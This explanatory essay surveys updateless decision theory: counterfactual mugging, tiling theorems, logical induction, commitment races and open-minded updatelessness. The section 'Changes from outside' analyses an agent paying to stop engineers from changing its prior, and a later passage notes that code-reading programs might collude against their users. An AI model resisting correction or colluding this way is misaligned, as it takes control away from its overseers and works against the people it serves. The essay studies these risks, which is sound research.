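Dai gives an example in which an updateless agent makes the same predictions as one that updates. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent announces a probability that the ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the color drawn. The policy with the best average score across all possible orders of the balls is to announce the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. The agent announces 1/2 at first, 4/9 if the first ball is red, and 0 once all five red balls are gone. It never has to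 set the probability of any order to zero. It can ignore the orders that don't fit what it has seen, because its present answer doesn't affect its score in those cases.

Demski and colleagues combine this kind of learning with counterfactual mugging. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent's prior is uniform over the possible biases, so its prior probability of heads is 0.5. Omega lets the agent watch several demonstration flips and then makes the toss that counts.

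In Version A, if that toss lands tails, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads *after the same demonstration flips*. The agent's response to one set of flips therefore has no effect on its reward after another, so it can choose each response separately. Its best policy is to estimate the probability of heads from the flips and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. With this prior, the estimate after *k* heads in *n* flips is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The agent pays after five heads in ten flips (an estimate of 1/2), is indifferent after nine in nine (10/11), and refuses after eighteen in eighteen (0.95). It acts as if it had updated on the demonstration flips, though not on the toss that counts.

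In Version B, Omega does not hold the demonstration flips fixed. If the toss lands tails, she works out the total probability that the agent would have paid on heads, counting every set of flips it might have seen, and gives it $100 with that probability. Call this probability *x*. The agent's policy is then worth

*x*(100 − 110*h*),

where *h* is its prior for heads before any flips. At 0.5 this is 45*x*, so the agent makes *x* as large as it can by paying whatever the flips show. It pays even after eighteen heads in a row, because its willingness to do so also raises its reward in worlds where the flips came out differently.

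The agent bases its choice on the flips only if Omega's reasoning takes them into account. Demski and colleagues generalize this by dividing the agent's prospects into branches, one for each observation it might make. The agent behaves as if it had updated on an observation when its response has a negligible effect on how well things go in the other branches and on how likely each branch is. Most everyday observations meet this condition, which is why the hiker's two methods agree.

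The two versions also show how long a difference in priors can last. Suppose a second agent's prior initially gives heads a probability of 0.95 but does not rule out any bias. In Version A, enough demonstration flips will lead both agents to the same choice, unless the coin's true chance of heads is exactly 10/11. In Version B, if Omega uses each agent's own prior to calculate *x*, the second agent's policy of paying is worth −4.50*x*, so it always refuses, while the first agent always pays, even if both have watched the same million flips.

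### Proving that the agent would keep its theory

An agent that already does what it would have committed itself to do seems to have no need to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues tried to turn this intuition into theorems, and believe that nobody had published such a theorem for UDT before. They call an agent's properties *tiling*, like tiles repeating across a plane, if they are reflectively stable in the weak sense that the agent has no motive to change them. An agent *trusts* its self at another moment if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the opportunity. Trust is relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

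No such theorem can hold in every possible world, because a world might punish agents for staying the same. The theorem for UDT 1.1 therefore assumes Policy Fairness, which requires that a policy's expected utility depend only on its effective behavior. For example, a fair world can't punish agents for being written in C++ instead of Python. The condition is much like Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem.

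The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes self-modification, such as that of a robot that will rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron.
2. Construct a second policy with the same outward behavior and no self-modification. The robot only pretends to use the soldering iron, and afterward does everything the rewired robot would have done.
3. By Policy Fairness, the two policies have the same expected utility.
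4. So no self-modifying policy is better than every policy without self-modification, and an agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The same argument does not work for CDT. A causal agent in the robot's position could also copy the rewired robot's behavior without changing its own circuits, but when the time came to take one box, it would follow CDT and take both. An agent using UDT 1.1 can rely on itself to keep copying the rewired robot because it chooses its whole policy at once and sticks to it.

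Under the theorem, the agent never strictly prefers to change its code, but it may still do so if it is indifferent between changing and keeping it. Policy Fairness also leaves out some ordinary reasons for rewriting a program, such as saving electricity, because it treats two programs with the same outward behavior as equally good, even if one uses half as much power.

Demski and colleagues do not find the result very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and the agent does not really make one decision while trusting itself to make another well. They also think it is unrealistic to build a powerful agent that works out its response to every situation in advance. They want a theorem that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which means it must allow for an agent that can't predict exactly what its later self will do and has to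 trust it on more general grounds.

### The harder case of UDT 1.0

An agent using UDT 1.0 makes its decisions one at a time, but it can have good reason to modify itself. In the button problem, an agent that would otherwise choose red in both rounds would gain by turning itself into a UDT 1.1 agent. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such traps do not occur. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each of that policy's acts to be at least as good as its own act in the same situation. From this and Policy Fairness, they prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. They regard the new assumption as bold and unjustifiable, because it comes close to assuming that the agent considers its own decisions good.

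A further theorem has the agent reason about its decision procedure. It replaces these assumptions with five others.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each modification fixes the agent's response to one other observation and can't force further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Making a modification is worth the same as pretending to make it and later doing what it would have forced |
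| Faith in Joint Argmax | The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving its later self to pick its part of the best pair of acts as by naming that act now |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the later act that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 later |

Suppose the agent considers a modification that would force a certain act later. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that this is worth the same as pretending to self-modify now and performing the act later. That pair of acts can't be better than the best pair available without self-modification. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the agent can expect at least the value of the best pair if its later self picks the second act in that pair. Action Coordination implies that its later self will pick that act if it follows UDT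 1.0, and the agent is certain that it will. So the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving its later self alone.

This proof respects the Vingean Principle better, since the agent knows what rule its later self will follow without knowing what it will do. But Demski and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The proof requires severe limits on self-modification, which they expect to be able to relax only partly, because an agent that learns from experience can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, which are hard to define without contradiction. And Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to know how good its later act will be before it knows what the act is, which they compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it.

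They present all of these results as preliminary sketches and say that such theorems are still far from yielding significant practical advice. A realistic version would have to deal with logical uncertainty, which the proofs largely set aside.

### A poor prior is as stable as a good one

The only condition the proof for UDT 1.1 places on the agent's prior is that policies with the same effective behavior have the same expected utility under it. The prior does not have to be accurate or even reasonable. Whatever probabilities the agent starts with, it will never strictly prefer to replace them.

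Suppose Omega's coin is in fact fair. The agent with a prior of 0.95 refuses to pay, so it misses out on an average of $45 a game. If somebody offers to change its prior to 0.5 before the toss, it declines, because it calculates that it would then pay, at an expected loss of $4.50. The agent with a prior of 0.5 would decline the opposite change, because it calculates that it would lose $45 on average. The theorem applies equally to both agents. In Version B, the first agent would still decline after watching a million flips come out half heads and half tails.

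Unlike a causal agent that expects to meet predictors, an updateless agent with a bad prior has no motive to change itself. The better it carries out its policy, the more reliably it acts on the errors in its prior, unless its designers have given it a way to revise that prior.

### Changes from outside

The theorems compare acts that the agent itself could take. They show that it has no motive to modify itself, which supports permanence by choice. They don't show that an engineer would fail if she tried to replace its prior, or that the agent would try to stop her. Demski and colleagues treat an AI system's attitude to being modified by humans as a separate application of trust. The system would have to trust the humans enough to let them change it or shut it down. None of the theorems establishes that it would.

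The agent's calculations could still give it a reason to resist. The agent with a prior of 0.5 would pay up to $45 before the toss to stop an engineer from changing its prior to 0.95. The agent with a prior of 0.95 would pay up to $4.50 to prevent the opposite change. But an updateless agent also considers how people respond to its policies. If its prior makes it likely that engineers will inspect its code and refuse to run a program that resists changes, its best policy may be to allow the change. Whether it resists depends on its goals and on what its prior implies about engineers, as well as on UDT. An agent whose prior is wrong about engineers may resist when it has nothing to gain.

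## How much should an agent work out before it commits?

An updateless agent has no motive to replace its prior, so a lot depends on when it settles on one. The priors discussed so far covered things an agent learns by looking, such as how a coin landed. An agent also learns by calculating, and until it finishes a calculation it can only assign probabilities to the answer. An agent that commits early has to rely on guesses about calculations it hasn't done, but one that waits may learn answers that remove its reason for making a commitment that had looked worthwhile.

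### Uncertainty about sums

*Embedded Agency* (2019) defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. A person who knows the definition of pi has all the information that determines its quadrillionth digit, but probably couldn't say whether that digit is even. Oesterheld and Demski (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that the usual theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent can do every relevant calculation. This assumption is unrealistic when somebody offers bets on remote digits of pi. It also leads to contradictions when the agent's environment contains a description of the agent, as it does whenever somebody predicts the agent's choices.

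Dai was aware of the gap when he proposed UDT. His program uses a "mathematical intuition" to assign probabilities to the results of each possible output, then maximizes expected utility. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he calls this way of handling mathematical uncertainty a "temporary placeholder".

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi so remote that nobody has computed it, instead of a coin. If the digit is even, she asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, she gives the agent $100, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. For an agent with no idea what the digit is, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, the same as with a fair coin.

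The agent now does the calculation and finds that the digit is even. Paying would cost it $10 and gain it nothing, so if it acts on this result, it refuses.

A logically omniscient updateless agent refuses to pay, even though it follows UDT and decides from its prior. Ordinary probability theory gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, so the agent is certain from the start that the digit is even. To get the $45, it needs a prior that reflects what it thought before it calculated the digit, so someone has to decide how much calculation comes before the prior and how much comes after.

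It is also unclear what Omega should imagine when the digit is odd. A coin could have landed the other way, but pi could not consistently have had a different digit. The digit can be calculated in many ways, including by several unrelated formulas, and Omega would have to make each of them fail in her imagined world, along with whatever else depends on them. If she overlooked the method the agent uses, her imagined agent would find the true digit. Her forecast would then depend on how the agent does its arithmetic, which seems unfair in much the same way as rewarding agents for choosing alphabetically.

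A change in the timing avoids this difficulty:

1. At first, nobody has the computing power to learn anything about the digit. Omega estimates the probability *x* that the agent will pay if the digit turns out to be even.
2. Later, everybody can compute the digit. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $100 with probability *x*. If it is even, she asks for $10.

Omega makes her estimate before she knows the answer, so she does not have to imagine false arithmetic. If she can foresee that an agent will work out the digit and then refuse to pay, its *x* is zero and it gets nothing, whatever the digit turns out to be. An agent that commits itself to paying in step 1 expects $45.

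### Prices on unproved sentences

If the prior is supposed to reflect what the agent believed before it did certain calculations, those beliefs should be reasonable, but it is hard to say what makes them reasonable. *Embedded Agency* explains that a probability distribution over mathematical statements must be either uncomputable or inconsistent. An agent running on a real computer will therefore have inconsistent beliefs, at least until it has proved more theorems.

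The best-known account of how to reason in this position is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016), which treats mathematical statements like stocks. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a logical inductor assigns a price to each sentence of arithmetic on day *n*, while a slow deductive process reveals more and more theorems. A price of 0.5 on "this digit of pi is even" means a probability of 50 percent.

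The inductor's prices are tested against traders, which are efficient programs that buy and sell sentences at the posted prices. A trader exploits the inductor if its losses are limited but its gains can grow without limit. An inductor satisfies the criterion if no trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, among other results, that such an inductor's prices converge and that the price of any provable sentence approaches 1. If a sequence of digits looks random to every efficient trader, the inductor learns to price each digit by its overall frequency, so its price for the claim that a remote digit of pi is even will end up close to 0.5.

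All of this is about the long run. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so the criterion doesn't restrict the prices on any particular day. An inductor can satisfy it even if its prices are absurd for the first thousand days. This matters here because an updateless agent that took its prior from an early day would act on that day's prices forever. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the method for practical use, and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out.

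Suppose that on day 3 an inductor assigns a price of 0.4 to "561 is prime", and an agent takes its prior from that day. Later, Omega tells the agent that 561 is not prime (it is 3 × 11 × 17) and asks for $10. She adds that if 561 had been prime, she would have given $100 to an agent that would have paid. Under the agent's prior, the policy of paying is worth 0.4 × $100 − 0.6 × $10 = $34. So the agent pays, even though it can do the multiplication and confirm that 561 is not prime.

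Omega takes no risk here, whereas with a fair coin she loses an average of $45 a game against an agent that pays. Anyone who knew which theorems the agent had not proved by day 3 could make such an offer about each one, and the agent would keep paying.

### Handing over to a smarter self

The agent could try to solve this by choosing a policy that specifies how to respond to each thing it might later prove, but such a policy is harder to choose for proofs than for observations, as Garrabrant (2017) explains in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*. In the usual models of UDT, the agent is logically omniscient from the start and learns only by observation, so it can write out a complete policy that its later selves can follow without thinking.

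An agent that learns mathematics becomes smarter over time. At the start, it is too limited to hold a policy that covers every possible proof, so it must hand control to a complicated program whose workings it doesn't understand instead of choosing a simple policy that it does. Garrabrant compares this to a person directing an AI system more powerful than they are. The person starts out in control because they design the system, but keeping control is not easy.

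Garrabrant's condition for reflective stability is that the agent's past and future selves never want different things. He thinks an agent can meet it only if a single "center of control" governs it throughout. The center has to be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later, more powerful agent has to keep serving it. Garrabrant does not say how to build one. A person who wants their future self to keep a promise only needs that future self to understand them, but the promises built into a center of control must also have been the right ones to make, even though the agent understood very little at the time.

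*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to get around the problem with an agent built from inductors that spread their belief over many logical theories. The design fails because it makes the agent updateless about which theory it is in, but not about the results of computations. These two kinds of ignorance are easy to confuse, but an agent can be undecided about which axioms are true and still have worked out the digit that Omega asks about.

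The proofs that updateless agents would choose not to modify themselves don't help either. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated and unreviewed follow-up to the work of Demski and colleagues, notes that their UDT 1.0 theorem assumes a coherent prior and logical omniscience. The follow-up tries to do without omniscience and weakens Faith in Joint Argmax, so that the later self may do somewhat worse than the original assumption required, as long as the shortfall vanishes on average as the agent keeps learning. Even if the proof is correct, we can infer little from a long-run average about a single irreversible commitment that an agent makes on day 3.

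### Choosing a policy early and thinking later

A more practical proposal, from Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, is to run a logical inductor for a small number of steps, *f*(*n*), and use its prices to choose a policy. The policy determines how the agent acts on the prices the same inductor reaches after the full *n* steps. If *n* is a million, *f*(*n*) might be a thousand. The agent makes its strategic choices while it is still fairly ignorant, but can use everything it learns afterward in whatever way the policy allows.

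In the digit version of counterfactual mugging, this agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute in *f*(*n*) steps, because it then assigns "even" a probability of about one half, and paying looks like a good policy.

The method also handles a form of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can think for longer than the predictor. Such an agent can retrace the predictor's reasoning, work out her forecast, and so learn what is in the opaque box before it chooses. It then takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but she can learn that agents like this take both boxes, so she leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent instead chose its policy after few enough steps for the predictor to repeat the whole calculation, it would choose to take one box, and she would foresee this and put in the million.

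All of this depends on *f*. If *f*(*n*) is too large, the agent already knows the digit when it picks its policy. If it is too small, the agent bases its policy on meaningless prices. Demski accepts that this is a trade-off, since an agent that wants to pay Omega over easier sums has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He calls the method "a dirty trick" and offers no principled way to choose *f*.

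One of Demski's examples shows how early an agent may need to commit. Somebody designs an agent to plant flowers, reads its code, and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant flowers than never exist. Once it knows it exists, it has nothing to gain from planting, so under Demski's method it plants only if it chose its policy before working out that it exists.

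A reader of the post suggested adding more stages, so that a very brief calculation decides how a longer one will choose the policy. Martín Soto, who worked on the problem with Demski in 2023, replied that they had tried something similar. Extra stages better protect the agent from learning things too soon, but they also leave more to a very early version of the agent that makes silly decisions. He regards the general problem as unsolvable. Choosing too early just means having learned too little, and choosing too late means having learned too much. Nobody can specify the right amount in advance without already knowing which information will matter.

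Soto and Demski had hoped for an agent that never needs commitments because it always acts as it would if it could bind itself. They built their framework from logical inductors so that the agent could keep learning mathematics. Soto reports that the work mainly strengthened his belief in the trade-off, because the framework still has a free parameter, which is what the agent should update on. He is fairly sure that only a completely updateless agent would never benefit from commitments, and he thinks complete updatelessness is a bad idea.

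He is more hopeful about particular cases, since an agent might notice that discoveries in some areas of thought are almost always safe, and learn freely there. Another commenter on Demski's post would rely on human intuitions about what to be updateless about. The commenter says that an AI system that updates on too little could hand control to beings that we don't think exist, and that updating on too much could make it miss chances to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

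### Slepnev's game

Bargaining gives agents a more ordinary reason to commit early. The only reason discussed so far is the chance of an offer like Omega's, which few agents will ever receive.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev in 2011. A person and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can perfectly simulate the person, who can't simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very good predictor.

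The person reasons that the agent will foresee whatever they write and respond with the largest number that still fits, so they write 9. The agent simulates them and sees the 9. It can write 1 and get a dollar, or write a larger number and get nothing, so it writes 1. The agent is the better predictor, but it gets $1 while the person gets $9.

The person correctly foresees the agent's response, so one could object that they are a perfect predictor too. But they made their forecast without simulating anything, just by knowing what sort of agent they were facing. The agent's extra ability only means that it learns about the 9 before deciding how to respond to it.

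The agent would do better if it had a fixed policy of writing 5 and the person knew this. They would then write 5 as well, because a larger number would get them nothing. An agent that chose its policy before simulating anyone might well choose this one, but it would already need to believe that people's choices depend on its policy. If the person will write 9 regardless, the policy costs the agent a dollar.

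### Chicken and the race to commit

In Slepnev's game, only one player tries to move first. If both players try to, they can end up worse off than if neither had. The standard model of this is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can either swerve (yield) or drive straight on (dare).

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 2 each | Agent 1, other 3 |
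| Agent dares | Agent 3, other 1 | 0 each |

Suppose each agent can either commit to daring right away or wait and see. An agent that waits will yield if the other has committed. If neither has committed, both yield.

One agent has thought about the game only briefly, and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the other agent waiting and then yielding. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 if it commits and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 if it waits, so it commits. If the other agent has the same beliefs, it commits too, and both get 0, when they could have had 2 each by waiting.

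The figure of 0.8 could easily be an early estimate from a logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* mentions this use of logical induction, in which the agent assigns a probability to the sentence that its opponent will cooperate, and revises it while looking for a proof. In the game above, committing looks better whenever this probability is over 0.5. An agent that thought for longer might realize that its opponent is reasoning in the same way, and its estimate would fall. But it has a reason not to think for longer, because if it worked out that the opponent was going to dare, the best it could do would be to yield and take 1. It commits now in the hope that the opponent will have to take its choice as given instead.

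Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in 2019 and called it a commitment race. Each agent wants to commit before it learns what the other will do, so an agent can gain an advantage by thinking less before it commits. This can happen even if neither agent sees the other move. If each can roughly predict the other, an agent can learn something just by thinking about the other that it would rather have learned after committing. *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that such races could push early human-level AI systems into making commitments with a limited grasp of what is possible.

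A causal agent that can rewrite itself has the same incentive to race to commit as a UDT agent if the other agent will inspect its code, because its commitment would then cause the other to yield. The race is dangerous for an updateless agent because its theory gives it no reason to reconsider afterward.

The example depends on how each agent sees the other. Two agents that knew they were exact copies, and reasoned about policies as UDT prescribes, would wait, because they each get 2 if both wait and 0 if both commit. The agents in the example collide because each thinks the other is probably more timid. A commitment also achieves nothing if the other agent can't predict or see it. Prediction can fail because agents have limited computing power, and an opponent can make itself hard to simulate or base its choice on random numbers that nobody can foresee.

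An agent can also make bullying unprofitable without always daring in return. Suppose its opponent has committed to daring, and the agent dares one time in three. The opponent then gets 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average, the same as if both had yielded. If the agent dares slightly more often than that, an opponent that foresees this does better by not committing. But against an opponent that dares anyway, an agent that dares one time in three gets 2/3 on average, less than the 1 it would get by always yielding.

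This works best when both sides agree on what outcome is fair. In Slepnev's game, one player might insist on an even split while the other believes it has earned 6 of the 10 dollars. If each is committed to punishing anything less than what it considers its fair share, they write 5 and 6 and both get nothing. More intelligence would not necessarily help, since each player might be confident that the other will come around to its idea of fairness.

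Researchers still know little about how agents that choose policies early would behave toward one another. Demski expected the results to change dramatically if the agents used different versions of *f*, so that one chose its policy after more thought than the other. As of 2026, *Math for AI safety* says that nearly all of the design space for programs that can read each other's code is unexplored. It warns that such programs might learn to cooperate against the people they work for.

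### Can information harm an updateless agent?

In 2024, Soto argued that these examples all reflect one trade-off. An agent that learns more can respond better to its circumstances, but others can exploit its responsiveness. He described updateless agents as scared to learn anything beyond their priors, and doubted that superintelligent systems would escape the problem just by being updateless.

Yudkowsky replied that this gets updatelessness backward. He thinks a rational agent should never have to stay ignorant, unless somebody is perversely punishing it for learning something. An updateless agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so it can look at whatever it likes without abandoning its policy.

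The digit of pi illustrates his point. An agent that has committed to paying Omega can compute the digit a minute later and use it for any other purpose. When Omega asks for the $10, the agent still pays, knowing that the digit is even. It loses nothing by knowing this, whereas an agent that would refuse to pay once it knew the digit has to avoid computing it.

Soto accepted the correction, saying that his picture of a frightened agent was a caricature and that an updateless agent may well decide to let a future act depend on future information. But it has to make that decision using its prior. In Chicken, letting its act depend on whether the other player has committed avoids collisions but leaves it open to bullying, while ignoring that information prevents bullying but risks a crash. Which is better depends on the agent's beliefs, so agents with different priors will decide differently.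 They may then fail to coordinate, even though each is handling information exactly as its past self wanted.

Soto thinks that if the agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, the problem only moves to that later decision. If the procedure for deciding takes all the information into account, others can exploit that dependence. Otherwise, the agent is still deciding based on its prior.

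Committing would be easier if the agent knew where each fact would be useful. Soto imagines an agent that expects a digit of pi to come up only once, on a television quiz. It could commit to computing the digit for the quiz and ignoring it everywhere else. A real agent does not know which situations it will meet, which facts will help in them, or even what facts there are to learn.

By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky and Soto no longer disagree about whether information can harm an agent that already has a good policy. Yudkowsky is right that it can't, provided nobody rewards ignorance for its own sake. But his reply does not address Soto's worry about how the agent gets a good policy, since it must choose one before doing the thinking that would show which policies are good.

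Soto also disagrees with what he takes to be Yudkowsky's view, that superintelligent systems would be clever enough to avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone. Soto accepts that they will solve many problems that look impossible to us, but thinks this one may get harder as the players get cleverer. A strong enough Go program can easily beat a human, but not a copy of itself. Better reasoning gives bargainers new ways to reach an agreement and also new ways to extract slightly more from each other. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily. This is a personal estimate, and nobody has observed such systems bargaining with one another.

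### Updating on computations but not on observations

One participant in the discussion proposed a compromise in which an agent updates on everything it calculates and nothing it observes. It would treat a coin toss as UDT prescribes but act on its best current mathematics. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so it would not rush to commit in order to stay ignorant. It could still cooperate in the more common Newcomb-like problems.

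The following table compares this agent with one that chose its whole policy before doing the relevant sums.

| Problem | Agent that chose its policy early | Agent that updates on computations only |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging with a fair coin | Pays | Pays |
| Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, computed before Omega asks | Pays | Refuses |
| Omega's offer about 561, with an early price of 0.4 on "prime" | Pays | Refuses |
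| Newcomb, with a predictor whose reasoning the agent can retrace | One box | Both boxes |
| Slepnev's game, after working out that the other player writes 9 | Depends on its prior | Writes 1 |

The compromise does best in the case of 561, where it stops the agent from paying for the sake of a false arithmetical claim. Its supporters also accept that it loses in the case of the digit of pi. The participant who proposed it saw no reason to think such offers would be common, and noted that an agent expecting one could commit beforehand.

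The last two rows are more worrying. Whenever the agent can outthink somebody, it can compute what they will do, and under the compromise it must then treat their choice as settled. Someone who thinks less can exploit this by being easy to predict, as in Slepnev's game. A predictor who reasons at least as hard as the agent doesn't cause this problem, because the agent can't finish calculating her forecast without finding out what it will do itself. So the compromise works best when others reason at least as hard as the agent, and becomes less reliable as the agent gets further ahead of them.

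Soto objected to the compromise mainly because other agents might not go along with it. If everyone updated on computations, nobody would gain from committing before thinking. But one agent that committed early could take advantage of all the others, so each has to guess whether the rest will hold back. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between computing and observing, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no clean boundary separates truths of logic from truths about the world. For example, an agent that reads a digit of pi from a printed table learns a fact of arithmetic by observation. The proposer answered that whatever comes in through the agent's sensors can count as observation, and whatever it works out internally as computation. Under that rule, reading the table is observation, but the agent's choice then depends on whether it looked the digit up or worked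 it out.

Another way to draw the line is by what the predictor holds fixed. Suppose Omega will ask the agent for $1 if a certain bit is 0. If the bit is 1, she will give the agent $2, provided it would have paid when asked. The agent can first look at a clue, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the bit three times in four. If it ignores the clue and always pays, it expects 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If it agrees to pay only when the clue is 1, it expects 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. As with the demonstration flips, the second figure is right only if Omega keeps the clue fixed when she considers what the agent would have done. The same goes for clues that the agent finds by calculating. It should work out everything the predictor will hold fixed, then choose its policy before working out anything else. But to apply this rule, the agent has to know how the predictor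 reasons, and it may not be able to find that out without learning what she predicted.

The compromise is also not reflectively stable. Suppose an agent that follows it expects Omega to ask about a digit it has not yet computed. By the agent's current beliefs, a policy of paying is worth $45, but it knows that once it has computed the digit, it will refuse if the digit is even. It therefore has the same motive to rewrite itself that a causal agent has before a scan, and would pay up to $45 to do so. Its successor would be updateless about every calculation that was unfinished at the time of the rewrite. Suppose two such agents rewrite themselves, one after a thousand steps of calculation and the other after a million. If Omega then asked both about a digit that takes ten thousand steps to compute, and the digit was even, the first would pay and the second would refuse. Learning more mathematics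 would give neither a reason to change its mind.

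## Can an updateless agent correct a poor prior?

An updateless agent has no motive to replace a poor prior, and pressure to commit early makes a poor prior more likely. Such a prior may give a possibility the wrong weight or leave it out. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin, 2023) deals mainly with omissions. For example, a player may not know a crucial rule of a board game until it comes up midgame, and a negotiator may never have imagined what the other side considers fair. Awareness growth means conceiving of a possibility for the first time.

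When its awareness grows, an open-minded updateless agent adopts the prior it now thinks it should have started with, had it been aware of everything it is aware of today. It then switches to the policy that is best under that prior, out of those that fit what it has already done. A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan. This can leave it without instructions, for instance if it discovers that the rules forbid a move the plan prescribes. It would then have to improvise, perhaps by following the closest plan that is still possible.

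### The crazy predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a version of Chicken. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first, having perfectly predicted how she will respond to each of his moves. She drives straight if he swerves, so her policy only has to specify what she does if he drives straight.

A normal predictor chooses his best reply to Alice's policy, so he swerves if she would dare and dares if she would swerve. A crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is. He may still be rational, since he might have unusual preferences or have committed himself to a principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of. Her payoffs are as follows.

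| Alice's policy if he dares | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | He swerves, she gets 0 | They crash, she gets −10 |
| Swerve | He dares, she gets −1 | He dares, she gets −1 |

Let *c* be her prior probability that he is crazy. A policy of daring is worth −10*c* and a policy of swerving is worth −1, so she should swerve if *c* is above 1/10.

Now suppose she has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She plans to dare and is certain that he will foresee this and swerve. He dares, and she realizes only then that some predictors might be crazy.

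### Why this is not updating

Alice can't get from her old beliefs to her new ones by Bayesian updating. She was certain that the predictor was normal, and updating never lowers a certainty. She had also given zero probability to what she has just seen, so Bayes' rule doesn't define a posterior. She needs a new prior, which has to come from some principle for setting priors.

One such principle is to divide probability evenly among the possibilities. Then *c* is 1/2, daring is worth −5, and Alice swerves. Macé and colleagues call this example unrealistic. A more careful Alice might ask what evolutionary processes shape the agents she could be bargaining with, and how often those processes would produce a crazy one.

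The contrast with updating is clearest when *c* is small. Suppose Alice decides that she should have given crazy predictors a prior probability of 5 percent. Daring then has an expected payoff of −0.5 and swerving −1, so she drives on as planned. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one in front of her must be crazy, and she is going to crash. She learned from seeing him dare that crazy predictors are possible, but she doesn't use it as evidence that she is facing one, because her policy also has to deter the normal predictors she might have met.

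An agent that updated would swerve at any value of *c*, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. Normal predictors would foresee that and dare.

### Revising without being exploited

If Alice would swerve under her new prior, a normal predictor has a reason to dare. His daring makes her aware of crazy predictors, so she swerves and gets −1, where her old policy would have gotten her 0. Macé and colleagues say that an adversary exploits an agent's awareness growth when he benefits from making the agent aware of something and the agent then does worse against him, judged by its new prior, than it would have before.

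They therefore define two open-minded agents. The ex-ante optimal agent always adopts the best policy under its new prior. The unexploitable agent does the same unless this would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy it found acceptable before. The two behave alike if nobody stands to gain from the discovery, as when a player comes across a forgotten rule, but they can differ in Alice's game.

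| Agent | Response when he dares | Expected payoff if *c* = 0.5 | Expected payoff if *c* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on what it sees | Swerves | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | Dares | −5 | −0.5 |
| Open-minded, ex-ante optimal | Swerves if *c* is above 0.1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | Dares | −5 | −0.5 |

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal agent, and the table supports this preference. If the predictor is equally likely to be normal or crazy, swerving loses 1 against a normal predictor but saves 9 against a crazy one. The unexploitable agent accepts the loss of 9 to avoid the loss of 1, which makes sense only if being exploited is worse than losing the same amount in some other way.

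One reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment loses value in the standard game, because a normal opponent yields only to someone who is really committed. On this view, if Alice suspects that her picture of the world is incomplete, she should include that suspicion in her prior from the start and then decide whether to commit. Defenders of the proposal agree that such a catch-all hypothesis could prevent some bad commitments. But Alice still has to decide what to do when the vague suspicion becomes a specific possibility, and they think she should judge by the better-informed prior. She does lose something against normal predictors, but whether she loses on balance depends on *c*, which her old prior didn't cover.

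### Choosing what to point out

Daniel Kokotajlo, who described commitment races, doubted that open-mindedness would end them. He imagined someone threatening an open-minded agent in a way it had never conceived of. The agent does not update on the threat, but its awareness grows, and it gives in. If agents can change each other's priors by behaving strangely, they still have a reason to commit to strange behavior before others do.

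The reply is that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, she would have swerved anyway, and normal predictors would still have taken advantage of that. Open-mindedness leaves her no worse off than full awareness would, and others can gain only by telling her things she would have wanted to know.

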